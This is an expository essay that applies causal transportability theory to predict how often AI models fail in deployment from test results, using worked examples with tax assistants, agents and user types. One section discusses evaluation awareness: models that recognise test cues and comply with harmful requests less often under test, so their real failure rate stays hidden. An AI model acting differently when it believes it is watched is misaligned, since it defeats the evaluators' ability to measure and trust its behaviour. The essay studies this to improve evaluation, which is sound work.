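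An evaluator with access to the deployed product can check much of this. Suppose 1,000 inputs produced 30 failures in the test. The evaluator sends the same inputs through the product, labels the replies by the same rule and counts 60 failures. Chance would very rarely produce a gap this large, so something in the chain from input to label has changed. The check requires control over the full input, though. If the product adds a hidden system prompt, the two sets of inputs were not identical, and the extra failures may come from the prompt.

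### Conversations and agents

For the first message in a conversation, the model has no effect on the full input. For later messages it does, because its earlier replies are part of W. Suppose a user instructs an agent to tidy a folder. The first full input might be identical in the test and in use, and then the agent's first command, perhaps to list the files, has the same distribution in both. The second full input contains the list. In the test it shows ten dummy files, and in use it shows client records. The graph becomes

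W₁ → R₁ → W₂ → R₂,

with arrows from M to both replies and a selection node at W₂, since the folders differ.

The invariance still holds at each step, because the reply is the same function of W₂ everywhere. But W₂ is now a mediator. An agent that asks for confirmation will receive different second inputs than one that starts deleting, so the evaluator can't take the distribution of W₂ from another agent's logs. Frauen and colleagues likewise describe agents and document-retrieval systems as sequences of actions whose intermediate outputs affect the final outcome.

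Agents also need a scaffold, the software that runs the model in a loop and passes its commands to tools. *AI Measurement Science* treats the model and scaffold together as the thing under test, because the scaffold's search strategy and error recovery contribute substantially to performance. An evaluator can do the same by defining m as the model and scaffold together, but the results then apply only to that pair. Including the scaffold in C instead allows for other scaffolds, but only to the extent that they act by changing the model's input. This doesn't capture the selection step in a scaffold that generates five replies and submits the best one, because that step comes after the model replies, as an output filter does.

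### The Stanford evaluation graph

The 2025 edition of Truong and Koyejo's textbook contains a causal graph of AI evaluation, which also has seven variables:

- D → θ ← A
- θ → Y
- B → β → Y
- F → Y

Here D is the training data, A is the architecture, and θ (theta) is the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. B is the benchmark's design, and β (beta) represents the properties of its items, such as difficulty. F is the formatting, including the system prompt, and Y is the score.

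Truong and Koyejo use the graph to work out when a score measures ability. In their account, a benchmark is valid if training data and architecture affect the score only through θ. They are asking why some models score higher than others, so the model's origins have to be variables. An evaluator who has fixed one model has also fixed D, A and θ, so M replaces all three. Item properties and formatting are both features of the text the model receives, so W covers both. The Stanford graph has no users and no deployment context. The textbook describes selection diagrams informally a few pages later but does not add selection nodes to the graph.

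The choice of variables affects which changes an evaluator can correct for. *AI Measurement Science* classifies a new prompt template as concept drift, which reweighting cannot correct for. If the graph includes the full input, a new template changes the input but leaves the mechanism unchanged, so the evaluator can rerun the test items in the new template. An update to the model's weights changes the mechanism whether or not the graph includes the full input.

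The Stanford graph also differs in how it represents contamination. It has a direct arrow from D to Y, because a model that memorized the test items scores well without the ability. In the diagram built here, contamination does not affect s-admissibility. If the model has memorized a question and fails on it 1% of the time, it will also fail 1% of the time when a user sends that exact question. The error comes from applying the 1% to other questions of the same type. The Stanford graph is still better for comparing the abilities of two models, because the diagram built here has no variable for ability.

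### Inputs that reveal a test

Some models can tell a test from real use, an ability that researchers call evaluation awareness. According to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), this ability can bias results in either direction. A model may behave well because someone is testing it, or badly because actions in a simulation have no consequences.

The selection nodes at C and W already cover the case where a model behaves one way in tests and another way in use, so the diagram doesn't need a selection node at the reply. The model's only information about its present situation is its full input. Cues that it is being tested, such as a multiple-choice format, an implausible company name or an inbox with only three emails, are all part of W. Whatever the model learned about tests in training is in the weights, which are the same in both places, so the difference between test and target is in the inputs.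 The diagram doesn't need a variable for the model's recognition of the test either, because recognition is a step inside f_R.

Suppose a model goes along with a particular harmful request 4% of the time when the input contains such a cue and 10% of the time when it doesn't. If every test prompt contains the cue and no real one does, the test measures 4% but the rate in use is 10%. An evaluator who recorded only the request would conclude that the model had changed. Reweighting can't help, because the test contains no inputs without the cue. The evaluator needs prompts that lack it, and these can be hard to write. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) warns that even small mismatches between a test environment and the real one can produce evaluation awareness.

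A model that refuses dangerous requests only when they look like tests is still equally dangerous in testing and deployment, but the danger doesn't show up on test inputs.

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) measured how much explicit cues change behavior. They gave 35 open models 200 harmful prompts from HarmBench, a public collection, in the original wording and in several variants that framed the same request differently. Another language model judged whether each reply complied. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original prompts, 13.2% of those announcing that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% of those describing the situation as real.

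Prompts that claimed to be real produced slightly less compliance than prompts that mentioned a grader, the opposite of what we would expect if models simply behaved better when they thought someone was testing them. These averages don't show that benchmarks overstate how safely models will behave in use, which is what Nayan and colleagues argue. But they do show that one added sentence can cut a failure rate by about a quarter or a third, which is reason enough to include such cues in W. The added sentences are artificial, though, since few real users say that their situation is real.

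The effects behind these averages differ widely between models. Framing a request as hypothetical raised compliance by 30 percentage points in one mid-sized model, but only 21 of the 140 combinations of model and framing had a statistically significant effect. When Nayan and colleagues labeled replies by searching for keywords instead of using a language model, only one combination had a significant effect. In a control with 120 harmless prompts, worded identically in each condition, the rates differed by 0.14 points on average. This is the result expected under the invariance, but harmless prompts are an easy test because models seldom refuse them. The models had at most 32 billion parameters, so these effect sizes may not apply to the largest commercial systems.

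A model can also recognize a test without changing its behavior. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could separate test prompts from deployment prompts using the internal activations of each of six models. But *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites earlier work in which only 5 of 25 models changed their compliance by more than one percentage point. Only the change in replies affects the failure rate, and an evaluator can measure it by running the same requests with and without the cue, without knowing whether the model recognized anything.

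### Prompts that a designer chose

The firm's clients ask unusual questions because of who they are and what they need, while a benchmark contains them because its designer put them there. Pearl and Bareinboim limit their theory to the first kind of difference, which they call "nature-induced". They treat the second as sampling selection and represent it with a node that has arrows pointing into it. Let K = 1 if the designer keeps a prompt. If the designer reads the prompts and picks the interesting ones, the diagram needs an arrow W → K. Both kinds of node can appear in one diagram, as *A Causal Framework for Making Individualized Treatment Decisions in Oncology* notes for medical data.

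The distinction matters because the evaluator can know the designer's rule exactly, whereas only data from the target can show how real users differ. Suppose a designer starts with 10,000 logged prompts, of which 9,000 are easy and 1,000 are hard, and keeps every hard prompt but only one easy prompt in ten. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that nothing but difficulty affects failure, and that the model fails on 2% of easy prompts and 20% of hard ones. The test set has 900 easy and 1,000 hard prompts, so the measured rate is 11.5%. Counting each easy prompt ten times undoes the designer's choice and gives the rate for the original logs:

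0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%.

That correction used no data from the target. If 30% of a new customer's prompts are hard, the failure rate there is 7.4%, but the evaluator has to get the 30% figure from the customer.

As long as the designer chooses prompts by their content, conditioning on the full input W also handles sampling selection, because it blocks the path K ← W → R → Y. This solves the earlier problem of test sets made from an old model's failures. Difficulty and adversarial wording are properties of the full input, so selecting for them doesn't change the new model's failure rate on each exact prompt.

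Choosing prompts by the same replies that the evaluator later counts adds an arrow from Y to K. Suppose a developer runs a model once on each of 1,000 prompts, each with a 10% chance of causing a failure, and saves the roughly 100 that fail. The saved replies have a failure rate of 100%. If the developer runs the model again on the saved prompts, about 10 will fail, because the new replies use new random numbers.

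## Which variables must be adjusted for?

The full input is s-admissible, but inputs almost never repeat, so evaluators group them by a summary, such as task category, language or type of user, then measure the failure rate in each group and reweight. Call the summary z. The failure rate within a group at the target is

P*(Y=1 | do(m), z) = Σ_w P(Y=1 | do(m), w) P*(w | z).

The first factor has no star because the same model fails equally often on the same input everywhere. The second factor is the mix of inputs within the group, which can differ between test and target. A task label is a proxy for the full input, as language skill was a proxy for age in Pearl and Bareinboim's example.

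### When a summary is enough

A group's failure rate carries over if the model fails equally often on every input in the group, because then the mix doesn't matter. It also carries over if the group contains the same mix of inputs in both populations. In a diagram, the same mix means that a selection node may point at the category Z but not at the full input W:

S → Z → W → R → Y.

Holding Z fixed blocks this path, so Z is s-admissible. If a second node points at W, the path from that node through W and R to Y stays open, because Z isn't on it. For Z to be enough, then, the populations may differ in how often each category occurs, but not in what people ask within it. If the routine questions in a tax test are mostly about filing dates, while those at the accounting firm are mostly about travel expenses, reweighting by "routine" and "unusual" won't correct for the difference.

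The product can also change the inputs within a category. Anthropic (2026) reported that the median Claude chat that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median session in Claude Code, its coding tool, had a single human prompt. The requests were similar, but by the end of the chat the model's input included a long history. An evaluator who measured failures on "blog posts" in one product and applied the rate to the other would be assuming that this history doesn't affect how often the model fails. It is safer to run the test inside the target's own product, which removes the selection node at the deployment context.

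### Task and user type

A hypothetical model fails more often on specialist tasks than on routine ones. It also fails more often for novices than for experts, because novices leave out details it needs. In the test, 80% of requests are routine. Experts wrote half of the routine requests and 90% of the specialist ones, because the developer hired specialists to write the latter. In the target, only 50% of requests are routine, and experts send half of the routine requests but only 30% of the specialist ones.

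| Task | User | Failure rate | Share of test | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Expert | 1% | 40% | 25% |
| Routine | Novice | 2% | 40% | 25% |
| Specialist | Expert | 4% | 18% | 15% |
| Specialist | Novice | 12% | 2% | 35% |

The raw failure rate in the test is

0.40 × 1% + 0.40 × 2% + 0.18 × 4% + 0.02 × 12% = 2.16%.

An evaluator who recorded only the task would find that the model fails on 1.5% of routine requests and 4.8% of specialist ones. Reweighting these to the target's mix of tasks gives

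0.5 × 1.5% + 0.5 × 4.8% = 3.15%.

Reweighting by task and user type together gives

0.25 × 1% + 0.25 × 2% + 0.15 × 4% + 0.35 × 12% = 5.55%.

We can find out which answer is right by drawing the relevant part of the diagram, where E is the user's type and T is the task. The test runs in the target's own product, so the deployment context needs no selection node.

- S_E → E and S_T → T, because both the users and the tasks they bring may differ.
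- E → T, because experts and novices bring different mixes of tasks.
- E → W and T → W, because both affect what the user writes.
- W → R → Y and W → Y, as before.

Adjusting only for the task leaves the path S_E → E → W → R → Y open. The 4.8% failure rate for specialist tasks is an average over a group of users that is 90% experts. In the target, only 30% of users are experts, and the rate for specialist tasks is twice as high, at 9.6%. Adjusting only for user type is even worse, because it leaves S_T → T → W → R → Y open and gives an estimate of 2.26%, barely above the raw rate.

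Task and user type together block every path from both selection nodes, so they form an s-admissible set and 5.55% is correct. This assumes that W has no selection node. If the "novices" in the test were contractors imitating novices, they may have written clearer requests than real novices do, in which case the 12% is too low.

Specialist requests from novices make up only 2% of the test but account for 4.2 of the 5.55 points. A test of 1,000 requests would contain 20 of them, so the estimate would be imprecise. A later section discusses this problem.

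### The collider trap

The adjustment may need to include user type even when both populations have the same share of experts. Suppose experts send half of the requests in both the test and the target, and the four failure rates are as before. In the test, 40% of experts' requests and 10% of novices' requests are specialist. The target product advertises specialist help to everybody, so 40% of requests from each group are specialist.

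The model fails on 2.6% of requests in the test and 4.1% in the target. Reweighting by task gives 3.2%, which corrects less than half of the error, even though the two populations have the same mix of users.

The only selection node in this diagram points at the task. User type also affects the task, so the task is a collider on the path

S_T → T ← E → W → R → Y.

Holding the task fixed opens this path. In the test, 80% of specialist requests come from experts, because novices rarely send any, while in the target 50% do. Among specialist requests, the user's expertise therefore depends on which population the request came from. Leaving the task out of the adjustment leaves the path S_T → T → W → R → Y open, so the evaluator has to adjust for both the task and the user's expertise.

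The direction of the arrow between user and task matters here. Suppose the users are staff at a help desk, and a manager assigns each task to an expert or a novice by a fixed rule. Now the task determines the user, and the path is

S_T → T → E → W → R → Y.

If the second help desk has more specialist tasks but the same rule for assigning them, holding the task fixed blocks both this path and the direct path from T to W. Task alone is then s-admissible, so the evaluator can ignore user type even though it affects failure. The test data might look the same in both cases, so the evaluator needs to know how tasks and users are matched.

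### Flagged and opt-in logs

The weights usually come from logs, which often contain only some of the traffic. Let K = 1 if a request is logged. When user type and task both affect whether a request is logged, K is a collider, and analyzing only the log means conditioning on it.

Suppose users make 10,000 requests in the target from the table, but the log holds only conversations they agreed to share. Experts share 20% of their specialist conversations, and the rate for every other combination of user and task is 5%. The log then contains 300 specialist requests from experts and 175 from novices, so experts appear to send 63% of the specialist requests when they really send 30%. An evaluator who knew the true mix of tasks but took the proportion of experts within each task from this log would predict a failure rate of 4.2% instead of 5.55%. If the firm knows the sharing rates, it can correct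 for this as it would for a test designer's selection, by dividing each count by its sharing rate. This gives 300 / 0.2 = 1,500 specialist requests from experts and 175 / 0.05 = 3,500 from novices.

Logs flagged because something went wrong distort the weights more. Suppose users report every failure and nothing else, and the evaluator estimates the mix of requests from these reports. Specialist requests from novices are 35% of the traffic but 76% of the reports. Weighting by share of reports gives an inflated failure rate of 9.7%, because the difficulty of these requests counts twice, once in their failure rate and again in their weight.

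Published usage studies also have such filters. Chin and Richmond (2026), in *Work at the Frontier*, analyzed more than 800,000 work-related ChatGPT messages from people in the United States, but had to exclude users who gave no department or role when they signed up for OpenAI's business product. Anthropic linked survey responses from about 9,700 Claude users to their usage and excluded people with fewer than five sessions in the study period, which probably removed many novices. These filters may matter little for the studies' own questions, but they matter more to an evaluator who uses the figures as weights for a population that includes the excluded users.

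### How coarse can the categories be?

If a model's behavior depends on the input only through a summary, adjusting for that summary is enough, even when the mix of inputs within each category is unknown. Dong and colleagues tested this with seven simple games from experimental economics. Their summary was the payoffs, meaning what each player would gain from each choice. For each game, they wrote 40 descriptions that told different stories but kept the same choices and payoffs. They prove that if a model responds only to the payoffs, an evaluation based on payoffs gives the same result for any set of descriptions with the same mix of payoffs.

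The models did not meet this condition. Dong and colleagues fitted a simple model that predicted a language model's choices from the payoffs, using some of the descriptions. They fitted a second one using only a new description, and compared how the two performed on that description using total variation distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. The distance averaged 0.349 across four language models. It was 0.052 for choices between lotteries, but 0.525 for the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide money with another. Asking the language models to reason step by step reduced the average from 0.373 to 0.326, but increased the distance slightly in the dictator game and by more in the ultimatum game, where the second player can reject the division.

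Total variation distance is the largest change that any score between 0 and 1 could show, so these distances don't mean that failure rates would change by 35 percentage points. Most scores would change less. The distance also compares two sets of predictions about the same choices, so small but consistent differences between predictions can add up to a large distance. A result that is easier to interpret is that knowing which description was used, in addition to the payoffs, explained a further 7.6% of the variation in choices without step-by-step reasoning and 3.4% with it. The four models were small or old, and Dong and colleagues measured choices, not failures. A stronger reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, had distances between 0.05 and 0.13, but they tried it only on the three games where the other models were most consistent.

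I think this is good evidence that an evaluator can't assume wording is irrelevant within a category, but weak evidence about how large the error would be. The contrast between games suggests that coarse categories are riskier for requests involving fairness or personal relationships than for calculations. Where wording matters, a category can still be s-admissible, but only if people in the test and the target word their requests the same way.

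Usage data suggest that user type matters within task categories too. In March, Anthropic (2026) compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users. The experienced users' conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed, as judged by Claude itself. Part of this gap arose because experienced users brought different tasks. Within the same narrow task, such as valuing a company, the gap was about 3 points. It was about 4 points after Anthropic also adjusted for the model, the country and whether the use was for work.

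Anthropic acknowledges that people who got poor results may have stopped using Claude, so the experienced group may contain mostly people for whom it had always worked well. Reweighting doesn't require experience to cause success, but it does require time since sign-up to mean the same thing in both populations, and it may not. If an accounting firm buys accounts for all its staff on the same day, everyone looks like a beginner, including people who have used other AI models for years. Medical researchers have the same difficulty when they adjust for a marker. *Effect heterogeneity and variable selection for standardizing causal effects* (Huitfeldt, Swanson and colleagues, 2019) discusses a gene that affects how people respond to codeine. Researchers without genetic data might adjust for ethnicity instead, but this works only as well as ethnicity predicts which variant a person has.

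Difficulty also varies within categories. In January, Anthropic found that Claude succeeds less often on tasks that would take a person longer. Two firms could have the same share of coding requests while one mostly asks for ten-line scripts and the other for whole applications. To account for this, an evaluator could split "coding" by how long the work would take a person.

To check whether a category is too coarse, the evaluator can split it by another feature, such as length, language or wording, and compare the failure rates. If the rates differ, as 4% and 12% do for specialist tasks, the evaluator needs to know how common each part is in the target. If they are similar, the evaluator can leave that feature out. This check only works for features that someone recorded. A later section covers programs that search for s-admissible sets automatically.

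### Using an older model's failure rate

Huitfeldt and colleagues think the adjustment described here is often unrealistic in medicine, because it must account for every cause of the outcome that differs between the populations. They contrast it with methods that transfer a ratio between two treatments, which must adjust only for the variables that change the ratio.

This alternative suits a firm that already uses an older model and knows how often it fails. Suppose the older model fails exactly twice as often as the new one for each of the four combinations of task and user. The older model's failure rate at the target is then 11.1%. The new model fails half as often in the test, so the firm can predict a failure rate of 5.55% for it without knowing anything about the firm's users.

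The prediction depends on the ratio being the same for everyone. Suppose the new model halves the failure rate everywhere except on specialist requests from novices, where both models fail 12% of the time. On specialist tasks in the test, the older model fails on 8.4% and the new one on 4.8%, a ratio of 0.57. The older model fails on 10.8% of the firm's specialist requests, so the firm would predict 6.2% for the new one, but the correct figure is 9.6%. User type changes the ratio here, so the firm has to adjust for it after all. Huitfeldt and colleagues note that few published arguments explain why an effect measure such as a ratio should stay constant outside the data in which researchers observed it. I would be especially cautious about assuming a constant ratio for language models, since developers often train a new model to fix particular weaknesses of the old one.

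### What to measure

A transport formula also shows what to measure. Pearl and Bareinboim regard this as its main use, and give an example in which researchers can leave two of the diagram's variables unmeasured. For the model above the formula is

P*(Y=1 | do(m)) = Σ_{t,e} P(Y=1 | do(m), t, e) P*(t, e).

The evaluator needs two sets of numbers:

- from the test, the failure rate of model m for each combination of task and user type;
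- from the target, the share of requests with each combination.

The second set is harder to get because it requires the joint share P*(t, e), and many organizations know only the separate shares of t and e. The ranges below follow from the failure rates in the example and depend on what the evaluator knows about the target.

| Known about the target | Possible failure rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% to 12% |
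| Half of requests are specialist | 2.5% to 7.0% |
| Half are specialist, and experts send 40% of all requests | 3.8% to 6.6% |
| The share of each combination | 5.55% |

An evaluator who has only the separate shares might multiply them as if task and user type were independent. That gives 5.2%, which is close here but could have been off by more than a percentage point in either direction. The rate in that row is lowest if novices send as few specialist requests as possible, and highest if they send all of them.

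The test and the target must also use the same rule to assign categories, or "specialist" will mean two different things. The units must match too. A failure rate per reply must be weighted by shares of replies, because shares of users would give too little weight to people who use the model all day. The formula also assumes that the choice of model doesn't affect the tasks people bring. If a better model encourages novices to try specialist work, shares from before its release will be out of date and the task will become a mediator, which the next section covers.

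### Which target shares are public?

The best public figures are for ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) gives monthly shares of messages by topic, by whether they are for work, and by the user's age group, up to September 2026. The data dictionary for an earlier release writes each table as a conditional probability, which shows how the tables can be combined. For example, multiplying P(topic | month) by P(age group | month, topic) gives the joint share of each topic and age group. Another table gives the share of each topic that is for work. No table covers expertise, and none gives topic, age and work together, so an evaluator who needed all three would have to make an assumption about how they are related.

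OpenAI bases these shares on 100,000 messages a month and adds noise to protect privacy. Some topics are broad enough that a model's failure rates could vary greatly within them, such as "Technical help", which combines calculations, data analysis and programming. But OpenAI publishes its classifier's instructions, so an evaluator can label test prompts by the same rule, though perhaps not with the same classifier model.

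The data cover only accounts that individuals manage, and OpenAI warns that they probably understate business and technical use. They are a reasonable source of weights for the general public's use of ChatGPT, but a poor one for an accounting firm's. For its language figures, OpenAI assigns each user the language of most of their messages, so a bilingual person's English messages may count toward Spanish. These figures are also relative to each language's share in July 2023, so on their own they show growth but not the current share.

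Work at the Frontier has some of the joint data that the other tables lack, because it links each message's task to the sender's occupation. Chin and Richmond found that 43.5% of messages about occupation-specific tasks came from people in a different occupation, with a range of 28% to 77% depending on the sender's occupation. A test in which specialists write 90% of the specialist prompts would be unlike this traffic. If we treat the people from other occupations as novices and replace the target's 70% with 43.5%, the predicted failure rate in the example becomes 4.5%. Some of those people surely know the task well, though. The study also didn't measure answer quality, so it can supply weights but not failure rates.

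Shares also go out of date quickly. Between November 2025 and February 2026, personal use rose from 35% to 42% of conversations in Claude's consumer product, and coursework fell from 19% to 12%. Anthropic attributes part of the change to winter holidays and an influx of casual users. Within a week, personal use rises from about 35% on weekdays to nearly 50% at weekends. On April 14, the day before the US tax filing deadline, tax conversations were eight times as common as on an average day in May. An accounting firm that counted its clients' questions in May would have the wrong weights for April.

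## What if no adjustment set exists?

Reweighting by task and user type requires that the model not affect the variables in the adjustment. Conversations violate this condition because users write their later messages in response to the model's replies, so a different model would have received different messages.

### Inputs that depend on the model

Suppose a model answers tax questions in two-round chats, and the evaluator counts failures in the second reply. After the first reply, the user either asks a follow-up or objects to the answer. The model fails on 2% of second replies after a follow-up and 12% after an objection, because it sometimes abandons a correct answer when the user disputes it. In the test, contractors object in 5% of chats, so the measured failure rate is 2.5%.

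The accounting firm's clients object more readily. Its logs come from an older model and contain objections in 30% of chats. Using that share as the weight gives

0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 12% = 5.0%.

This is wrong too. The new model's first replies are clearer, so clients would object in only 10% of chats, and the correct rate is 3.0%.

The diagram has the same form as the earlier one for an agent, with a selection node at the second input, W₂. Because W₂ is s-admissible, the first two steps in deriving the transport formula still hold:

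P*(Y=1 | do(m)) = Σ_w P(Y=1 | do(m), w) P*(w | do(m)).

The last step, which replaced P*(w | do(m)) with P*(w), fails because the model influences w. The weights have to be P*(w | do(m)), the distribution of inputs that this model would receive from these clients.

Pearl and Bareinboim cover such cases in a theorem that gives three ways to show that an effect P*(y | do(x)) is transportable:

1. It is trivially transportable.
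2. Some set Z is s-admissible, and P*(z | do(x)) is itself transportable. The treatment may affect Z.
3. Some set R blocks every path between treatment and outcome, and P*(r | do(x)) is transportable. The effect is then Σ_r P*(y | r) P*(r | do(x)).

The second and third conditions replace one transport problem with another that lies closer to the treatment, so the analyst may have to apply the theorem several times.

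Their example is a drug trial that measures both cholesterol and heart disease. The trial shows that cholesterol is a good surrogate, meaning that the drug's effect on cholesterol predicts its effect on the disease. Manufacturers then start selling other products that lower cholesterol, which changes how cholesterol responds to the drug. The selection node points at cholesterol, Z, which is s-admissible. If the drug and cholesterol have no hidden common cause, then P*(z | do(x)) = P*(z | x), and the formula is

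P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z | x).

Researchers can therefore update the old result by measuring cholesterol in people who now take the drug, without waiting years to see who develops heart disease. If there is a hidden common cause, they can run a second experiment that measures only cholesterol.

For the tax model, P*(z | x) would be the share of clients who object when they use the new model, but nobody at the firm has used it before release. One solution is to assume the older model's conversations are a good enough substitute. OpenAI does this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, where a new model writes the next reply in conversations that an older one began. The paper calls this a single-turn approximation that may miss how users and the model adapt to each other. OpenAI has measured the resulting error, which a later section discusses. In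 the tax example, the assumption turns 3.0% into 5.0%.

The theorem's third condition offers a weaker assumption, which is that clients react in the same way to the same reply whichever model wrote it. Suppose the old logs show that clients object to 5% of clear first replies and 55% of confusing ones. Half of the older model's first replies were confusing, hence the 30%. The evaluator runs the new model on the firm's own first messages and finds that 10% of its replies are confusing. The expected share of objections is

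0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 55% = 10%,

which leads to the correct failure rate of 3.0%. Pearl and Bareinboim derive a formula of the same form:

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) Σ_r P(r | do(x)) P*(z | r).

If hard questions produce both confusing replies and objections, the evaluator must hold the first message fixed as well. The old logs must also contain every kind of reply the new model writes.

### The general test

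A transport formula can exist even when the theorem does not give one. A more general criterion starts from P(y | do(x), s*), the effect in the target, and rewrites it with the do-calculus until no term contains both a do-operator and a selection variable. The source experiment can supply terms with a do-operator but no selection variable, and the target's records can supply terms with a selection variable but no do-operator. A term that contained both would require an experiment in the target. According to Pearl and Bareinboim, an effect is transportable if and only if such a rewriting exists.

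The cholesterol example passes. Rule 1 removes s* from P(y | do(x), z, s*) because cholesterol is s-admissible. Rule 2 lets an analyst replace do(x) with an observed x when nothing confounds x and z, which turns P(z | do(x), s*) into P(z | x, s*).

The criterion doesn't tell the analyst which rules to apply or in what order. Bareinboim and Pearl supply an algorithm, sID, that works it out from the diagram:

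1. Remove every variable that has no influence on the outcome.
2. Put the remaining variables other than the treatment into groups, so that two variables share a group if a chain of hidden common causes connects them. The effect becomes a product with one factor for each group, summed over the variables that the question doesn't mention.
3. For each factor, try direct transport from the source experiment and calculation from the target's records, breaking the factor into smaller ones where possible.
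4. If neither works for some factor, stop and return the part of the diagram responsible.

The algorithm is complete, so it finds a formula whenever one exists. If it fails, no formula is valid for every model that fits the diagram, and a larger source experiment will not help. The analyst needs a different kind of data or a further assumption, such as that two causes have additive effects.

Completeness also depends on what data the analyst is assumed to have. The algorithm assumes that researchers can run any experiment in the source and that the target's records cover every variable, including the treatment. An evaluator working before release has no target records of the new model. For the two-round chat, the algorithm would return a formula containing P*(w | m), the distribution of inputs that the new model receives from clients, which nobody can yet observe. The evaluator therefore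 has to check whether each starred term in the formula can be estimated from the available data.

Sometimes the experiments possible in the source are limited too. In *Causal Transportability with Limited Experiments*, Bareinboim and Pearl (2013) ask whether researchers can learn the effect of cholesterol on heart failure when they can assign people's diets but not their cholesterol levels. In one diagram, they can do so by assigning diets and comparing people on the same diet who have different cholesterol levels. Similarly, an outside tester of a product with a router can choose the full input but not the model. If the router uses only that input and chance, and the product reveals which model answered, then the failure rate of model m on input w estimates P(Y=1 | do(m), w).

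A transport formula can exist even when no adjustment set does. *Generalizing experimental findings: identification beyond adjustments* (Karvanen, 2022) gives the example of a hypothetical trial of gene therapy for leukemia. The therapy lowers some participants' blood cell counts, which can lead to infections that make them quit. The participants also have different backgrounds from the patients in the target population. Earlier researchers had presented this as a case where no adjustment works, but Karvanen found a formula using do-search, a program that tries sequences of do-calculus rules. The analyst must set the blood cell variable in the formula to some value. Any value gives the right answer in theory, but a poor choice can bias estimates from small samples. Tests of chatbots have the same structure if bad replies make some users leave before the evaluator records the outcome.

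### Two worlds with the same data

As in the language-skill example, two models that fit the diagram and the data but disagree about the target are enough to rule out a formula. Bareinboim and Pearl construct such a pair for the smallest non-transportable diagram, which has a hidden common cause of treatment and outcome and a selection node at the outcome. Let u be a fair coin flip, and let s be 0 in the source and 1 in the target. Outside experiments, x = u in both worlds. The outcome is

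- World A: y = (x ⊕ u) ⊕ s
- World B: y = (x ⊕ u) ∨ s

Here ⊕ gives 1 when its two inputs differ, and ∨ gives 1 when at least one input is 1.

In the source, s = 0 and both equations reduce to y = x ⊕ u, so the two worlds produce the same records and experimental results. In the target's records, x always equals u, so y is always 1 in both worlds. If someone sets x = 1 for everybody in the target, y equals u in World A and half of the people have the outcome, whereas everyone has it in World B.

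People in that target were already taking the treatment. Before release, an evaluator has even less to go on. Suppose the new tax model opens half of its chats with a clarifying question, which the older model never does. Let r = 1 if the first reply is a clarifying question, and w = 1 if the user's next message leaves out facts that the model needs. The new model fails on 2% of second replies when the message is complete and 12% when it isn't. A hidden trait u makes 10% of people careless, in the test and at the firm alike. The user's message is

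- World A: w = u
- World B: w = u ⊕ (r × s)

The worlds differ only when r and s are both 1, which is when a client of the firm receives a clarifying question. In World B, most clients find these questions annoying and answer them badly.

| What the evaluator could measure | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete messages from contractors, with either model | 10% | 10% |
| Incomplete messages from clients, with the older model | 10% | 10% |
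| New model's failure rate in the test | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| New model's failure rate at the firm after release | 3.0% | 7.0% |

In World B, 90% of clients who receive a clarifying question send an incomplete message, so half of all messages are incomplete and the failure rate is 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 12% = 7.0%. We could not tell which world is real from more tests with contractors or more logs from the older model. Trivial transport is unavailable because no client has used the new model yet.

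### Bounds

Without a formula, an evaluator can still work out which failure rates are possible. Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, look for the highest value a target quantity can take in any model compatible with the diagram and the source data. The same search can also find the lowest value.

A binary variable with one binary cause can respond in only four ways: it can always be 0, always be 1, copy the cause or reverse it. Jalaldoust and colleagues therefore replace the unknown background factors with a probability for each kind of response. These probabilities must reproduce the data, and they must be equal in two populations wherever the diagram has no selection node. A computer then searches for the probabilities that give the most extreme target rate. For diagrams with many variables, the method uses neural networks to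 represent the mechanisms.

For the clarifying question, the search is simple enough to do by hand. In the old logs, clients send incomplete messages 10% of the time after an ordinary reply. After a clarifying question, the share could be anything from 0% to 100%. Half of the chats open with a clarifying question, so between 5% and 55% of all messages are incomplete, and the failure rate is between 2.5% and 7.5%. As Jalaldoust and colleagues point out, a larger source sample does not remove this kind of uncertainty.

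They also show that a classifier with a low error rate in the source can have a high one in the target. In one simulation, a classifier had error rates of 1% and 4% in two source populations, but it relied on a feature whose mechanism could differ in the target. Its error rate was 49% in one target and 90% in the worst target that the diagram allowed. Another classifier used a feature with a stable mechanism. Its error rates were 3% and 5% in the sources and stayed low in every possible target. The source error rates alone gave no reason to prefer the second classifier.

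Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, derive bounds for a harder problem, in which an observer has records of an AI system's decisions but can't run the system in the new setting. They assume the system chooses the option with the best expected result under a causal model it has learned. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and the observer wants to predict its choice for patients whose blood pressure a second drug has changed. Two learned models fit all the observed data. Under one, the first treatment succeeds for 20% of these patients and the second for 80%. Under the other, the rates are 80% and 40%, so the observer can't tell which treatment the AI would choose.

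Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer who knows that some mechanism has changed, but not how, can't use past behavior to rule out any decision. Observing the system in more environments narrows the bounds, and data on the new patients can too. An evaluator who can run the model avoids much of this problem, because they can measure its response to any particular input. The difficulty for the tax model is that nobody knows which inputs the clients will send.

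### How different could the failure rates be?

Bounds that allow a mechanism to change in any way are often too wide to be useful. Sensitivity analysis narrows them by assuming a limit on how far the mechanism can change. In the earlier example with two tasks and two types of user, the estimated failure rate for the target was 5.55%. If each group's failure rate in the target could be anywhere from half to twice its rate in the test, the overall rate would be between about 2.8% and 11.1%.

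| Whose failure rate may differ by a factor of 2 | Possible failure rate in the target |
|---|---|
| No group's | 5.55% |
| Only novices with specialist requests | 3.45% to 9.75% |
| Every group's | 2.8% to 11.1% |

The middle row would suit an evaluator who worries only that the contractors imitated novices badly. Its range is still wide because that group accounts for most of the failures.

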